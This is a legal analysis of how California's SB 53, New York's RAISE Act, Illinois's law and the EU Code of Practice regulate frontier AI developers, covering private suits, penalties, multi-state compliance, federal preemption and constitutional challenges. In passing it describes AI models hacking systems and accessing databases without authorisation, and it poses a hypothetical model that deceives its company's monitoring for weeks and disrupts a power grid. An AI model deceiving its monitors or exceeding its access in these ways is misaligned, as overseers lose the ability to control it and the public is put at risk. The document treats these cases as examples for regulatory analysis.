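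The case looks stronger against some defendants than others. The complaint opens with four examples: an attempt to hack a university library, unauthorised access to an Australian health database, a false report to the Philadelphia police and a bypassed paywall around Georgia's vote data. The press reports cited for these examples concern OpenAI and Anthropic. For Google, Meta and SpaceX, the opening paragraphs mainly cite general warnings from company leaders and researchers.

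The companies can also argue that the Legislature considered stricter rules and chose disclosure, so a court should not use an unfairness claim to impose a ban. That argument has limits because California's Supreme Court distinguishes conduct the Legislature has expressly permitted from conduct it has merely not prohibited, and SB 53 does not expressly permit unsafe testing. But judges can decline to decide UCL claims that would require them to make complex policy, and a claim over whether five companies may continue to build frontier AI would be an obvious candidate.

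### Whether private plaintiffs can borrow SB 53

SB 53 leaves enforcement to the attorney general, apart from the whistleblower suits that Regulatory Oversight (2025) describes. A company would argue that the Legislature knew how to create private suits and deliberately limited them to employees.

A court could let a private plaintiff use California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) to seek an injunction requiring a developer to follow its own framework under SB 53, although no court has decided the question. California's Supreme Court has allowed private plaintiffs to use the UCL to enforce laws that gave them no right to sue, including, in 1998, a criminal ban on selling cigarettes to minors. Plaintiffs can generally do this unless the other law bars such suits. California's main consumer privacy statute bars them by providing that nothing in it can serve as the basis for a private right of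 action under another law. SB 53 has no equally explicit clause. Its restriction applies to civil penalties, which private UCL plaintiffs cannot recover anyway.

A larger obstacle is that, since 2004, private plaintiffs can sue under the UCL only if they lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging. Someone who was merely worried by OpenAI's framework would not qualify, but a business that paid for a model because it relied on a false safety claim might. Organisations have an easier route, because the California Supreme Court held in 2023 that an organisation can meet the requirement by diverting resources to counter a practice that threatens its mission. The groups suing the five developers may rely on that rule.

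The groups' complaint does not invoke SB 53 in its caption or opening paragraphs, and the Act would be a poor fit for their goal. They want a court to stop conduct that they consider dangerous even if the companies follow every plan. A claim that borrowed the Act's requirements could at most force the companies to follow their own plans and publish what the Act requires.

Private plaintiffs who want compensation also have to sue under other laws, because the UCL does not provide damages. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) takes the usual approach of combining a UCL claim with claims for product liability and negligence.

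The attorney general could probably also use the UCL to seek penalties from smaller frontier developers that break SB 53. The Act's own penalties do not apply to these developers.

### What the penalties could add up to

SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is 400 times the UCL's $2,500, but UCL violations can be far more numerous, and courts have some freedom in how they count them. In 2022 an appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson under the UCL and a related false advertising statute for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. At $1,250 per violation, that is more than 240,000 violations.

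In a hypothetical example, a developer sends 100,000 customers in California a false statement that it always monitors dangerous tests. It then loses control of its models 80 times and reports none of the incidents. The state sues two related companies under the UCL, or one of them under SB 53. The table shows the maximum penalty under each way of counting.

| What counts as one violation | Number | UCL, two defendants | SB 53, one defendant |
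|---|---|---|---|
| Making the statement | 1 | $5,000 | $1 million |
| Each loss of control | 80 | $400,000 | $80 million, if the Act required a report of every one |
| Each customer who received the statement | 100,000 | $500 million | Probably $1 million, for making one false statement |

The UCL total in the last row is 100,000 × $2,500 × 2. Penalties are higher under SB 53 if a court counts documents or incidents, and higher under the UCL if it counts people. The $80 million figure is also unrealistic, because most losses of control that injure nobody fall outside SB 53's reporting duty. A court would rarely impose the maximum under either law. SB 53 ties the penalty to the severity of the violation, and under the UCL a judge must also consider how long the misconduct lasted, whether it was wilful, and the defendant's wealth.

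Data Privacy and Security Insider (2025) calls $1 million "a high ceiling" that is likely to encourage compliance. That may be true of a company just above the revenue threshold, but it is hard to believe of OpenAI. Even $500 million would be less than 0.1 percent of OpenAI's estimated value of $730 billion, though it would still be painful to pay in cash and shareholders would notice. Florida's penalties, capped at $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, 2026), would add up faster.

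An injunction could cost OpenAI more than any of these amounts if it delayed a major training run. The claim for profits is harder to value, because an internal test produces no revenue directly and the state would have to trace revenue to the unlawful practice.

As of early December 2026, California appears to have filed no case seeking penalties under SB 53. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex in February led to no public action, and the penalties that Xinhua describes in the November suit are UCL penalties. An investigation may be under way, since the attorney general does not normally confirm them. The state could also ask to add an SB 53 claim to its existing case. Steptoe gives failure to publish or update a framework as an example of a violation, which would be the easiest kind to prove and also the easiest for a large company to avoid.

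## Whether one compliance programme satisfies every jurisdiction

From 1 January 2027, a large developer that already publishes a safety framework for California will need nearly the same document for New York. Lawyers disagree about how much extra work this will involve. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the two states' frameworks and transparency reports as identical, and Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) considers it feasible to take a single approach to both laws. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), however, calls parts of New York's law a "marked departure" from California's and the result "another unique state standard".

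The experts' assessments mostly describe different parts of the law. The published documents are nearly the same in both states, but the deadlines, filings and, above all, regulators differ.

### What New York copied

The texts match because Assemblymember Alex Bores, the RAISE bill's sponsor, negotiated a compromise that adopted much of California's wording. According to MultiState, Governor Kathy Hochul had reportedly threatened to replace the whole bill with California's law or veto it. The compromise kept several of the bill's own provisions, including the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

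New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires the same ten subjects in a framework as California's law, and the same contents in a transparency report. Both states allow a system card to serve as the report. A developer can therefore publish one framework for both states and one report for each model. Davis Polk's *New York joins California in regulating development of frontier AI models* (2026) advises developers to reuse the procedures they built for California. Before the RAISE Act was amended, Michael Atleson of DLA Piper told Cybersecurity Law Report that a developer complying with California's law should be "most of the way there".

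The New York and California requirements are still not quite identical. New York requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject, while California requires it to describe how the developer "approaches" the subject. Atleson doubts that the words "in detail" will matter, and he is probably right about companies with long, specific frameworks. But in its compliance framework, OpenAI promises only "appropriate" mitigations for misaligned models inside the company and calls most of its tiers for loss of control exploratory. New York's attorney general could argue that this isn't a detailed description, an argument that would be harder for California's attorney general to make.

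New York also copied California's definition of a critical safety incident, but different officials will apply it. Cal OES told legislators in August that the Hugging Face attack did not meet California's threshold. That interpretation does not bind New York's regulator, which could read the clause on deceptive models more broadly. A developer that bases its incident procedure only on Cal OES's reading might then fail to report an incident that New York considers reportable.

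The definition of catastrophic risk leaves similar room for disagreement. Michael Borgia of Davis Wright Tremaine told Cybersecurity Law Report that the words "foreseeable" and "material" let companies set aside risks they can plausibly call unforeseeable or immaterial. Two regulators may well disagree about whether such a claim is plausible.

### What New York changed

New York's shorter deadline for reporting incidents is the easiest difference to deal with. A developer can meet it for every incident and send California the same report early, since both states accept amended reports later. Davis Polk describes incident reporting as a duty of "large developers", but the Act imposes it on every frontier developer, including smaller ones.

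The disclosure statement is new work because California has nothing like it. A privately held developer must list everyone who owns 5 percent or more of it, or did at any time in the past five years. A publicly traded developer need only list owners of 50 percent or more. The developer must renew the statement every two years and whenever its information changes materially, so a private laboratory that raises money every few months could have to refile after any round that creates a new 5 percent owner. The regulator must publish a list of the developers that have filed, giving the public its first official list of companies that consider themselves large frontier developers.

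New York also treats the confidential summaries of risk from internal use differently from SB 53. New York's office must agree to any schedule other than every three months, so Davis Wright Tremaine suggests that developers consider negotiating a less frequent one. More importantly, the office may share the summaries with other government bodies, and must consider sending them to the attorney general where appropriate. SB 53 has no such clause for these summaries. A company that sends both states the same text should therefore write it on the assumption that New York's attorney general, who can sue, may read it.

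The Assembly version of the amendment also has a small drafting flaw. It exempts reports on internal risk from New York's public records law but cites section 1421, when the duty to send the summaries is in section 1422. A court would probably treat this as a slip, but a company with sensitive summaries might ask the office to confirm that they are exempt.

New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section like California's. MultiState reports that Bores's office thought the state's labour law already covered most of the relevant conduct. A company can open its Californian reporting channel to staff in New York, although the Act does not require this.

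Bradford Newman of Eversheds Sutherland told Cybersecurity Law Report that large developers will have to build for the most rigorous law unless they leave a jurisdiction. Leaving New York would be difficult because the RAISE Act covers models developed, deployed or operated "in whole or in part" in the state, so an engineer using an unreleased model at a Manhattan office might bring the model under the law. SB 53 has no express territorial limit. Morrison Foerster thinks it may therefore apply outside California, while Cooley notes that California courts generally presume that state laws do not.

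Marian Waldmann Agarwal of Morrison Foerster told Cybersecurity Law Report that a common compromise is to build a baseline that meets about 90 percent of a company's obligations everywhere, then add what each jurisdiction requires. Some companies take the risk of stopping near 90 percent. That would be unwise in New York, because the remaining obligations include the disclosure statement, and a large developer is not allowed to operate a frontier model there without one.

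### The office in the Department of Financial Services

New York has put a new office, Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), in charge of the law. On 21 September 2026, Governor Hochul announced its first full-time employee, deputy director Marc Gilman (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Gilman is a technology lawyer who used to run compliance at an AI security company and teaches the subject at Fordham's law school. By mid-November, DIGIT had opened registration for large developers, who must register by 1 January (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*). Attorney General Letitia James, who can sue for the larger penalties, has a separate unit to enforce the law.

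DIGIT is a small office, but it belongs to the Department of Financial Services, which Borgia called "one of the most ambitious and aggressive technology regulators in the country". Borgia said that the department's involvement could make a big difference to enforcement. Vivek Mohan of Gibson Dunn expects the department to bring the "supervisory mindset" of a banking regulator. He thinks it will vigorously enforce clear requirements, such as the filing and the fee, but finds it harder to predict what it will do about vague ones, such as which incidents count. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the department has been at the forefront in cybersecurity for almost a decade, and thinks it may seek a similar lead in AI.

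The lawyers' predictions are based largely on DIGIT's power to make rules, including rules that add reporting or publication requirements. The Act gives three examples of what such rules might cover: information following a critical safety incident, plans and protocols for sharing information, and sending frameworks to the office. Cal OES has no comparable general power.

DIGIT could use this power to make the two laws much less similar. It might, for instance, specify how detailed a framework must be and what a risk summary must contain, or require a follow-up report 30 days after an incident. Each rule would be modest, but together they would require companies to prepare a separate set of documents for New York.

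The power probably does not extend to safety standards. Hochul said in September that the state could look into an AI "kill switch", but the Act's wording concerns reporting and publication. Lawmakers had also removed the original ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk. A rule requiring a kill switch would invite the objection that DIGIT was restoring by regulation what the Legislature had removed.

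DIGIT does not appear to have proposed any rules as of early December 2026. A company preparing for January therefore has to work mainly from the statute and the registration form. Davis Polk notes that DIGIT must give notice and take comments before adopting a rule, so developers should normally have some warning.

In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) proposes that New York share confidential reports with other states through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. If New York did so, officials in those states could compare what a company had told each of them, and the company would benefit more from giving them all the same facts than from tailoring each filing.

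### Where Illinois fits

Law firms were similarly divided over Illinois's law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the three state laws share the "same core regulatory template", while Levi and colleagues write that Illinois adds to an "emerging patchwork".

Apart from the annual audit, the differences are small, but some affect documents that a company might expect to reuse unchanged. The text that the Illinois Senate passed, published by the Illinois General Assembly, requires a large developer to provide the risk summaries in its transparency report in a machine-readable format. An ordinary PDF written for California may not be enough, so producing a structured version for every release would be sensible. The Illinois text sets the usual deadline for incident reports at 72 hours, as in New York, so a developer could send the same short report to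 both states. CSIS gives the Illinois deadline as 15 days, which does not match the text.

Companies could also face local rules in New York. California and Illinois both prevent their cities and counties from regulating in this area, but New York's RAISE Act does not. Mohan thought the state's lawmakers may have expected local bodies to act on related matters later.

None of the three states accepts compliance with another state's law as compliance with its own, but each can accept certain federal standards. California and New York can let a developer meet their incident-reporting requirements by following an equivalent federal rule. In Illinois, following a designated federal standard can count as compliance with the Act more broadly, if the standard also requires independent audits. Davis Polk observed in May that no such federal incident-reporting standard existed.

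Reusing one framework also carries a risk, because a single broken promise can violate all three laws. Suppose a developer fails to run a test promised in its single published framework in 2028, when the framework duty will apply in Illinois. Each state could seek up to $1 million for a first violation. If the developer failed again, California could seek up to another $1 million, and New York and Illinois up to $3 million each.

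First failure: $1 million + $1 million + $1 million = $3 million

Second failure: $1 million + $3 million + $3 million = $7 million

The total of $10 million is still small for OpenAI or Google. But three attorneys general would have reason to investigate the same missing test, and each could look for evidence the others had overlooked.

### Why the European Union needs a different file

The EU's rules cover more models and more kinds of harm than the state laws. As of May 2026, according to CSIS, Epoch AI had counted three models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the American threshold, and about fifteen more between that and the EU's threshold of 10^25. The count of three is probably too low, since it includes only models from xAI and OpenAI, while Anthropic has published a framework under SB 53. The EU's AI Office can also designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk, but no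 American regulator can extend the state laws to a model below the threshold.

If a company tested a model only for the dangers in the state laws, its EU documentation would be incomplete, because the EU's Code of Practice also covers risks to society, such as large-scale manipulation and harm to fundamental rights. The Code also requires outside evaluation, unless the model is similar to one already considered safe enough or the company cannot find suitable experts.

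The main documents also go to different readers. In the United States, companies publish the framework and the transparency report on their websites and send the state little beyond incident reports and short risk summaries. Under the Code, a company gives the AI Office its full framework and a detailed report on each model's risks and safeguards. It has to publish only summaries, and only where publication helps to assess or reduce the risks. The European documents can therefore be longer and more candid than anything on the company's website.

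A company could sensibly write the European version first and shorten it for the American public, but it has to keep the versions consistent. If it reported to the AI Office that a test was inconclusive but presented the same test as reassuring on its website, California's attorney general could use the difference as evidence of a misleading statement.

The EU has its own timetable for incidents. According to CSIS, the time a company has to report one under the Code depends on the harm:

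- two days if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure;
- five days if it involves a major breach of cybersecurity;
- ten days if somebody dies;
- 15 days if it damages people's health, property or fundamental rights, or the environment.

CSIS concludes that developers have longer to report in the EU than under most American bills, but the comparison with New York depends on the harm. New York requires developers to report a death within 72 hours if it results from a critical safety incident, and the EU allows more time. For a power cut, the EU's deadline is a day shorter than New York's.

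Since August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents and access to a model, while the state regulators mostly depend on what companies send them. The Office prefers to start with dialogue, so it will probably first approach most companies with questions about their documents, and companies that have signed the Code have an agreed structure for answering them. After four months it is too early to judge how readily the Office will move from questions to fines, but companies have good reason to answer carefully because the fines can rise with turnover.

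### Whether signing the Code helps in America

Signing the EU Code has no legal effect under the three state laws, since their equivalence clauses recognise only federal standards. A separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly would have treated a developer as complying with one of the bill's requirements if the developer had a similar safety protocol and agreed to be bound by the safety rules adopted under Article 56 of the EU AI Act, which covers codes of practice. SB 315 has no such clause.

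Signing the Code makes it a good deal easier to comply with American law. A company that has assessed a model's weapons, cyberattack and loss-of-control risks to satisfy the Code has already done most of the technical work for an American transparency report. If it used outside evaluators, it can describe their role in that report too. CSIS cites a 2025 Oxford study that found a great deal of alignment between the Code and the companies' own safety frameworks. OpenAI went furthest in combining compliance, using one document for both regimes.

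Combining the Code and SB 53 frameworks in one document carries a legal risk that the law firms' alerts do not discuss. The Code is voluntary, but SB 53 requires a developer to comply with whatever is in its framework. If a company puts a European commitment on election manipulation into that document and then ignores it, California could argue that the company has broken its own framework, even though SB 53 does not mention manipulation. The company would answer that SB 53 concerns only catastrophic risk. It could avoid the argument by stating in the document which sections apply in which jurisdiction.

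### One model release under all four regimes

Suppose a private developer with $2 billion in annual revenue has offices in California and New York and has signed the EU Code. It trains a model using 3 × 10^26 operations, uses it internally over the winter, and releases it in the United States and Europe on Monday 1 March 2027. At 9 a.m. on Wednesday 10 March, its engineers find that the model has deceived the company's monitoring system, hacked into a European electricity company and seriously disrupted the power supply. They conclude at once that this is a critical safety incident.

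| Stage | California | New York | Illinois | European Union | What the company can reuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| During training | No filing | No filing | No filing | Notice to the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will reach 10^25 operations | The estimate of computing power |
| By 1 January | Framework already online | Same framework; disclosure statement to DIGIT | Disclosure statement to the emergency agency; no framework until 2028 | Full framework to the AI Office | Most of the framework; much of the company information |
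| Every three months, unless on another schedule | Internal-risk summary to Cal OES | Summary to DIGIT | Summary to the emergency agency | No matching quarterly filing | One summary for all three states |
| Release, 1 March | Transparency report online | Same report | Same report, with machine-readable summaries | Model report to the AI Office; technical documentation; public summary of training data | Test results and risk assessments |
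| Incident, 10 March | Report by 25 March | Report by 9 a.m. on 13 March | Report by 9 a.m. on 13 March | Report by 12 March | The date and basic description |

The company can write one transparency report for the three states, and its test results will also support the European model report. The training data summary is separate work because the state laws in the table do not require one. The disclosure statements also need information that the safety team won't have, such as who owned 5 percent of the company four years ago.

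The incident is harder to handle with a single document. The EU's report is due on Friday, New York's and Illinois's on Saturday morning, and California's twelve days after that. If the power cut puts lives at imminent risk, the company must also warn an appropriate authority within 24 hours, before any of the other reports is due. By the time it writes to California, it may know that the model had been deceiving its monitors for weeks, which would make its earlier reports look incomplete. None of the three states requires an amended report, but a company that corrected the record only in California would leave New York and Illinois with an account it knew was out of date. The safest course is to keep one dated log of the facts, base every report on it, and send each correction to all four authorities on the same day.

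## Whether federal law or the courts will remove the duties

A general counsel building a programme for four authorities might first ask whether Congress will override the state laws or a court will strike them down. Neither appears to have happened by early December 2026. The federal drafts that have advanced furthest would replace the state duties with federal ones, so a First Amendment ruling is the larger threat to disclosure requirements.

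### Why an executive order is not enough

Under the US Constitution, valid federal law displaces state law that conflicts with it, which lawyers call preemption. Congress can preempt state law expressly, by banning certain state rules in a statute. Courts can also infer preemption where federal law leaves the states no room to regulate a field, or where a company cannot obey both laws. A federal agency can preempt state law only with powers that Congress gave it.

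An executive order instructs the executive branch, so it cannot cancel a state statute. In 2008 the Supreme Court held in *Medellín v. Texas* that a memorandum from President George W. Bush could not make Texas courts reconsider a death sentence. President Trump's order of 11 December 2025 against state AI laws likewise left SB 53 intact, and it took effect three weeks later.

The order directed federal officials to look for other ways to challenge state laws. The Justice Department had to set up a task force to sue states, and the Commerce Department had to list burdensome laws and put conditions on some broadband funding. The instruction most relevant to SB 53 went to the Federal Communications Commission, which had to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. But the commission regulates communications, and it is hard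 to find a statute that gives it power over AI developers' safety plans.

The order criticised Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination by name, but not SB 53. The task force appears not to have challenged SB 53 in court so far. If it sued, it would need much the same constitutional arguments that a company could make.

### The bills in Congress

Congress could remove the state duties, but it has struggled to agree on how. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In March 2026 the White House recommended a law that would stop states from regulating AI development but let them keep enforcing general laws, such as those against fraud. By September, members had introduced dozens of AI bills, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026).

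A House draft bill released in June, from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would affect frontier transparency laws most directly. It would require large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks. States could not make or enforce laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The draft would also write existing federal AI programmes into law, according to Kelley (2026) in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*. One safety group objected that it did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI" (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)).

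That ban would probably cover most of SB 53, since the frameworks the law requires concern how companies build and test models. California could argue that the transparency report requirement would still apply, because a developer has to publish the report only when it deploys a model. The ban would suspend the state laws without repealing them, so they could apply again after three years. A company that dismantled its state compliance programme in 2027 might have to rebuild it in 2030.

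In September, Senate negotiators were considering a much stricter draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. A developer that hoped federal law would free it from SB 53 could end up with a regulator able to stop a launch.

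Neither draft appears to have become law. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then must start again.

### What a federal version of SB 53 would leave in place

SB 53 already lets a federal standard replace one of its duties, the reporting of critical safety incidents. Cal OES may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document if its reporting rules are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter, and if its purpose is to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. The federal standard need not require any report to California.

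A developer that wants to use the designated federal standard must tell Cal OES. The developer then counts as complying with California's incident-reporting section as long as it meets the federal standard, and failing to meet that standard violates SB 53. Federal guidance that is voluntary elsewhere could therefore become enforceable in California against a developer that chose to follow it. Cal OES must withdraw the designation if the federal standard stops meeting the conditions for it. The clause doesn't cover frameworks, transparency reports or the summaries of risk from internal use. Cal OES could also miss incidents that companies report only to the federal government.

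If Congress copied all of SB 53 into federal law and banned state laws on the same subject, a developer would still have to write a framework, follow it, publish a report at each release and report incidents. It would no longer have to file a disclosure statement in New York or hire an auditor for Illinois. The changes in enforcement could matter more. California's attorney general might lose the power to seek penalties unless Congress let state attorneys general enforce the federal law, and a federal regulator might be either more or less willing to act.

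A federal ban on state AI regulation would leave the EU's duties in place, and probably also claims under general state laws, like those in California's suit against OpenAI. But OpenAI could argue that a court order about how it tests models would amount to state regulation of AI development, so the ban's wording would matter a great deal to that case.

### The dispute over one national standard

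AI companies and their investors argue that a developer can't sensibly train one version of a model for Illinois and another for Texas, so the strictest large state can set policy for people who have no vote there. They also say that risks such as biological weapons and attacks on infrastructure are matters of national security, on which federal agencies have information that states lack. The investor a16z would leave the regulation of model development to Congress and let states punish harmful uses.

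States answer that Congress has not written a national standard to replace their laws. If Congress banned state laws first and wrote federal ones later, nobody could enforce a safety framework in the meantime. When he signed SB 53, Governor Newsom accepted that California might have to align its law with a national standard that protected the public at least as well. State officials also have reason to prefer a federal floor, which would set minimum duties and let states go further, while companies want a ceiling that states could not exceed.

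The companies' case is weak against the documents the three states now require, because one framework and one transparency report will satisfy nearly all of those requirements. The case would be stronger if New York's regulator added reporting rules and more states adopted their own audit requirements, because developers could then face real duplication that a federal floor would not prevent.

### xAI's challenge to a related law

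The closest legal challenge is to a different California statute, AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI available to Californians to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data. The summary must cover twelve topics, including the data's sources and whether the data contains copyrighted or personal information. Elon Musk's company xAI sued on 29 December 2025, calling the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" (Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025)).

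xAI made three arguments, which Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law* summarises. It said that the law took its trade secrets without compensation, compelled it to speak in violation of the First Amendment, and was too vague to follow. The speech claim depends heavily on which of three tests a court applies:

- Under strict scrutiny, the state needs a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored law. Few laws survive.
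- Under intermediate scrutiny, the state must show that the law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary.
- Under the most lenient test, the state may require purely factual and uncontroversial information if the duty is justified and not unduly burdensome.

On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. In the extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), Bernal treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help people choose between competing models. A customer might want to know whether a model was trained on particular medical data. Bernal was tempted to apply the most lenient test but used intermediate scrutiny, because the Supreme Court has rarely used the lenient one outside misleading advertising. Bernal found it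 a "distinct possibility", but not likely, that xAI would win on this point.

Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) reports that the trade-secrets claim failed at this stage because xAI had pleaded it in a "generalized, abstract" way. Judge Bernal accepted that details about data sets could hypothetically be trade secrets. On vagueness, he found that the list of topics made the term "high-level summary" clear enough for now.

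xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, and called the decision "flawed from top to bottom" (Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*). California replied that the law served "an important governmental interest" in transparency, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. xAI put its case to the court on 18 November, and the court had published no decision ten days later, as Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, noted.

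xAI wants strict scrutiny, and a broad ruling in its favour could endanger SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. Ben Rashkovich of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, which filed a brief supporting California, expects the state to win. A spokesperson for Americans for Responsible Innovation, which signed the brief, also put xAI's chances at "probably pretty low". Both groups have an obvious interest in the outcome, but Bernal's ruling gives some support to their forecast.

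### The climate ruling that could matter more

Nine days before the xAI hearing, the Ninth Circuit decided a challenge to two California climate disclosure laws. AI does not come up in the decision, as far as the law firms' accounts show, but the court's reasoning is more relevant to SB 53 than Bernal's.

The Ninth Circuit let California keep requiring large companies to report emissions from their own operations and purchased energy. According to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026), the majority compared these factual disclosures to "product warnings in capital markets" and applied intermediate scrutiny. It applied strict scrutiny to a duty to report emissions from suppliers and customers, and to a second law, SB 261, that required reports on climate-related financial risk. The court held that both probably violate the First Amendment.

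SB 261 failed because it required opinions as well as facts. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that companies had to predict legislation, litigation and reputational damage, and judge how climate change should affect their strategy. The court saw these as value-laden judgements on a politically contested subject.

No court has applied this reasoning to SB 53. The table shows where it would probably lead.

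| Duty under SB 53 | Closest comparison | Exposure to a First Amendment claim |
|---|---|---|
| Basic facts in a transparency report | Training-data summaries; a company's own emissions | Low |
| Incident reports | Facts about a company's own operations | Fairly low |
| Frontier AI framework | Partly a description of procedures, partly a judgement about future dangers | Moderate |
| Summaries of catastrophic risk assessments | Climate-risk reports | Highest |
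| Whistleblower protections | Ordinary employment rules | Low |

A company challenging the risk summaries would point out that a catastrophic risk is, by definition, a possible future event, and that experts and politicians disagree about its likelihood. It could also cite *NetChoice v. Bonta*, in which the Ninth Circuit in 2024 blocked a California duty to assess how online services might harm children. Companies would have given those assessments to the state in confidence, so the confidentiality of SB 53's summaries to Cal OES would not necessarily keep a court from blocking that requirement too.

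California can reasonably answer that SB 261 required companies to report how a changing climate would affect them, while SB 53 requires developers to report on the dangers of their own products. A test result such as "The model solved 80 percent of the simulated attacks" is a fact that a customer can use. A developer may also conclude that the risk is negligible, so the Act does not force it to endorse California's view. But a statement that the remaining risk is acceptable looks much more like an opinion, and a court could uphold the duty to report test results while striking down the duty to evaluate them.

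The state would also need evidence. The court credited studies showing that mandatory reporting had cut emissions by about 7 to 8 percent, but it rejected another of California's justifications, preventing misleading speech, because the record did not support it. California has no comparable study of SB 53.

If a court struck down the duty to publish a framework, the duty to follow one would have little left to apply to. The court would then have to decide which other parts of the Act could remain in force without it. The Ninth Circuit left a similar question to the trial court in the climate case, where striking down the supplier provision could still invalidate the whole emissions law.

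If developers defeat transparency laws in court, they could face more direct regulation. The court suggested that California could regulate emissions directly instead of requiring climate-risk reports. Applied to AI, that reasoning favours direct limits on releases, like those in SB 1047, over disclosure requirements.

### Interstate commerce, vagueness and trade secrets

The other constitutional arguments apply less well to these laws. The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between the states, and courts infer that a state may not discriminate against outside businesses or burden interstate trade far more than a law's local benefits justify. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although most of the cost fell on farmers in other states. SB 53 treats Californian and outside developers alike, and many of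 the companies it covers are based in California. The known estimates of compliance costs are also small. New York could also defend the RAISE Act by citing its express territorial limit.

xAI's suit against AB 2013 won't settle this point. Simpson (2026), in *xAI v. Bonta*, lists claims under the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments only. The business groups in the climate case did make an interstate-commerce claim, but the November ruling did not decide it.

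Vagueness is a more plausible argument against part of SB 53. Bernal's reasoning supports the framework duty, because the Act lists ten subjects just as AB 2013 lists twelve topics. The definition of a critical safety incident is harder to defend, because it leaves "loss of control" undefined and covers deception that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". But Bernal also refused to consider xAI's questions about kinds of systems xAI had not shown that it had. A company would therefore do better to raise the argument if California accused it of failing to report a particular incident. OpenAI would have had a good example if California had accused it of failing to report the Hugging Face attack.

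The trade-secrets claim is the weakest of the three against SB 53. Courts treat trade secrets as property, but SB 53, unlike AB 2013, lets developers redact them from published documents. A company would have to show that California had rejected a justified redaction, or that even a redacted document revealed something valuable.

### Why lawyers advise companies to comply meanwhile

After the climate ruling, Morrison Foerster told companies to keep filing the emissions reports the court had left in place. WilmerHale advised them to be ready to support the figures they had filed. Both stressed that the decision was preliminary. The trial court must still decide the merits, and the full Ninth Circuit or the Supreme Court could review the ruling.

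The same reasoning applies to SB 53, which no court appears to have blocked. Even a company that expects xAI to win its appeal would be unwise to wait for the ruling, because the case challenges a different statute, and only as it applies to xAI. A Ninth Circuit ruling also wouldn't bind the federal courts in New York or Illinois. Rashkovich warns that repeated requests for injunctions could leave laws "pausing or possibly unpausing unpredictably", which would be difficult for a company that has stopped preparing.

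A company might get little notice of a ruling. The Ninth Circuit ruled on the emissions law on 9 November, the day before the first reports were due.
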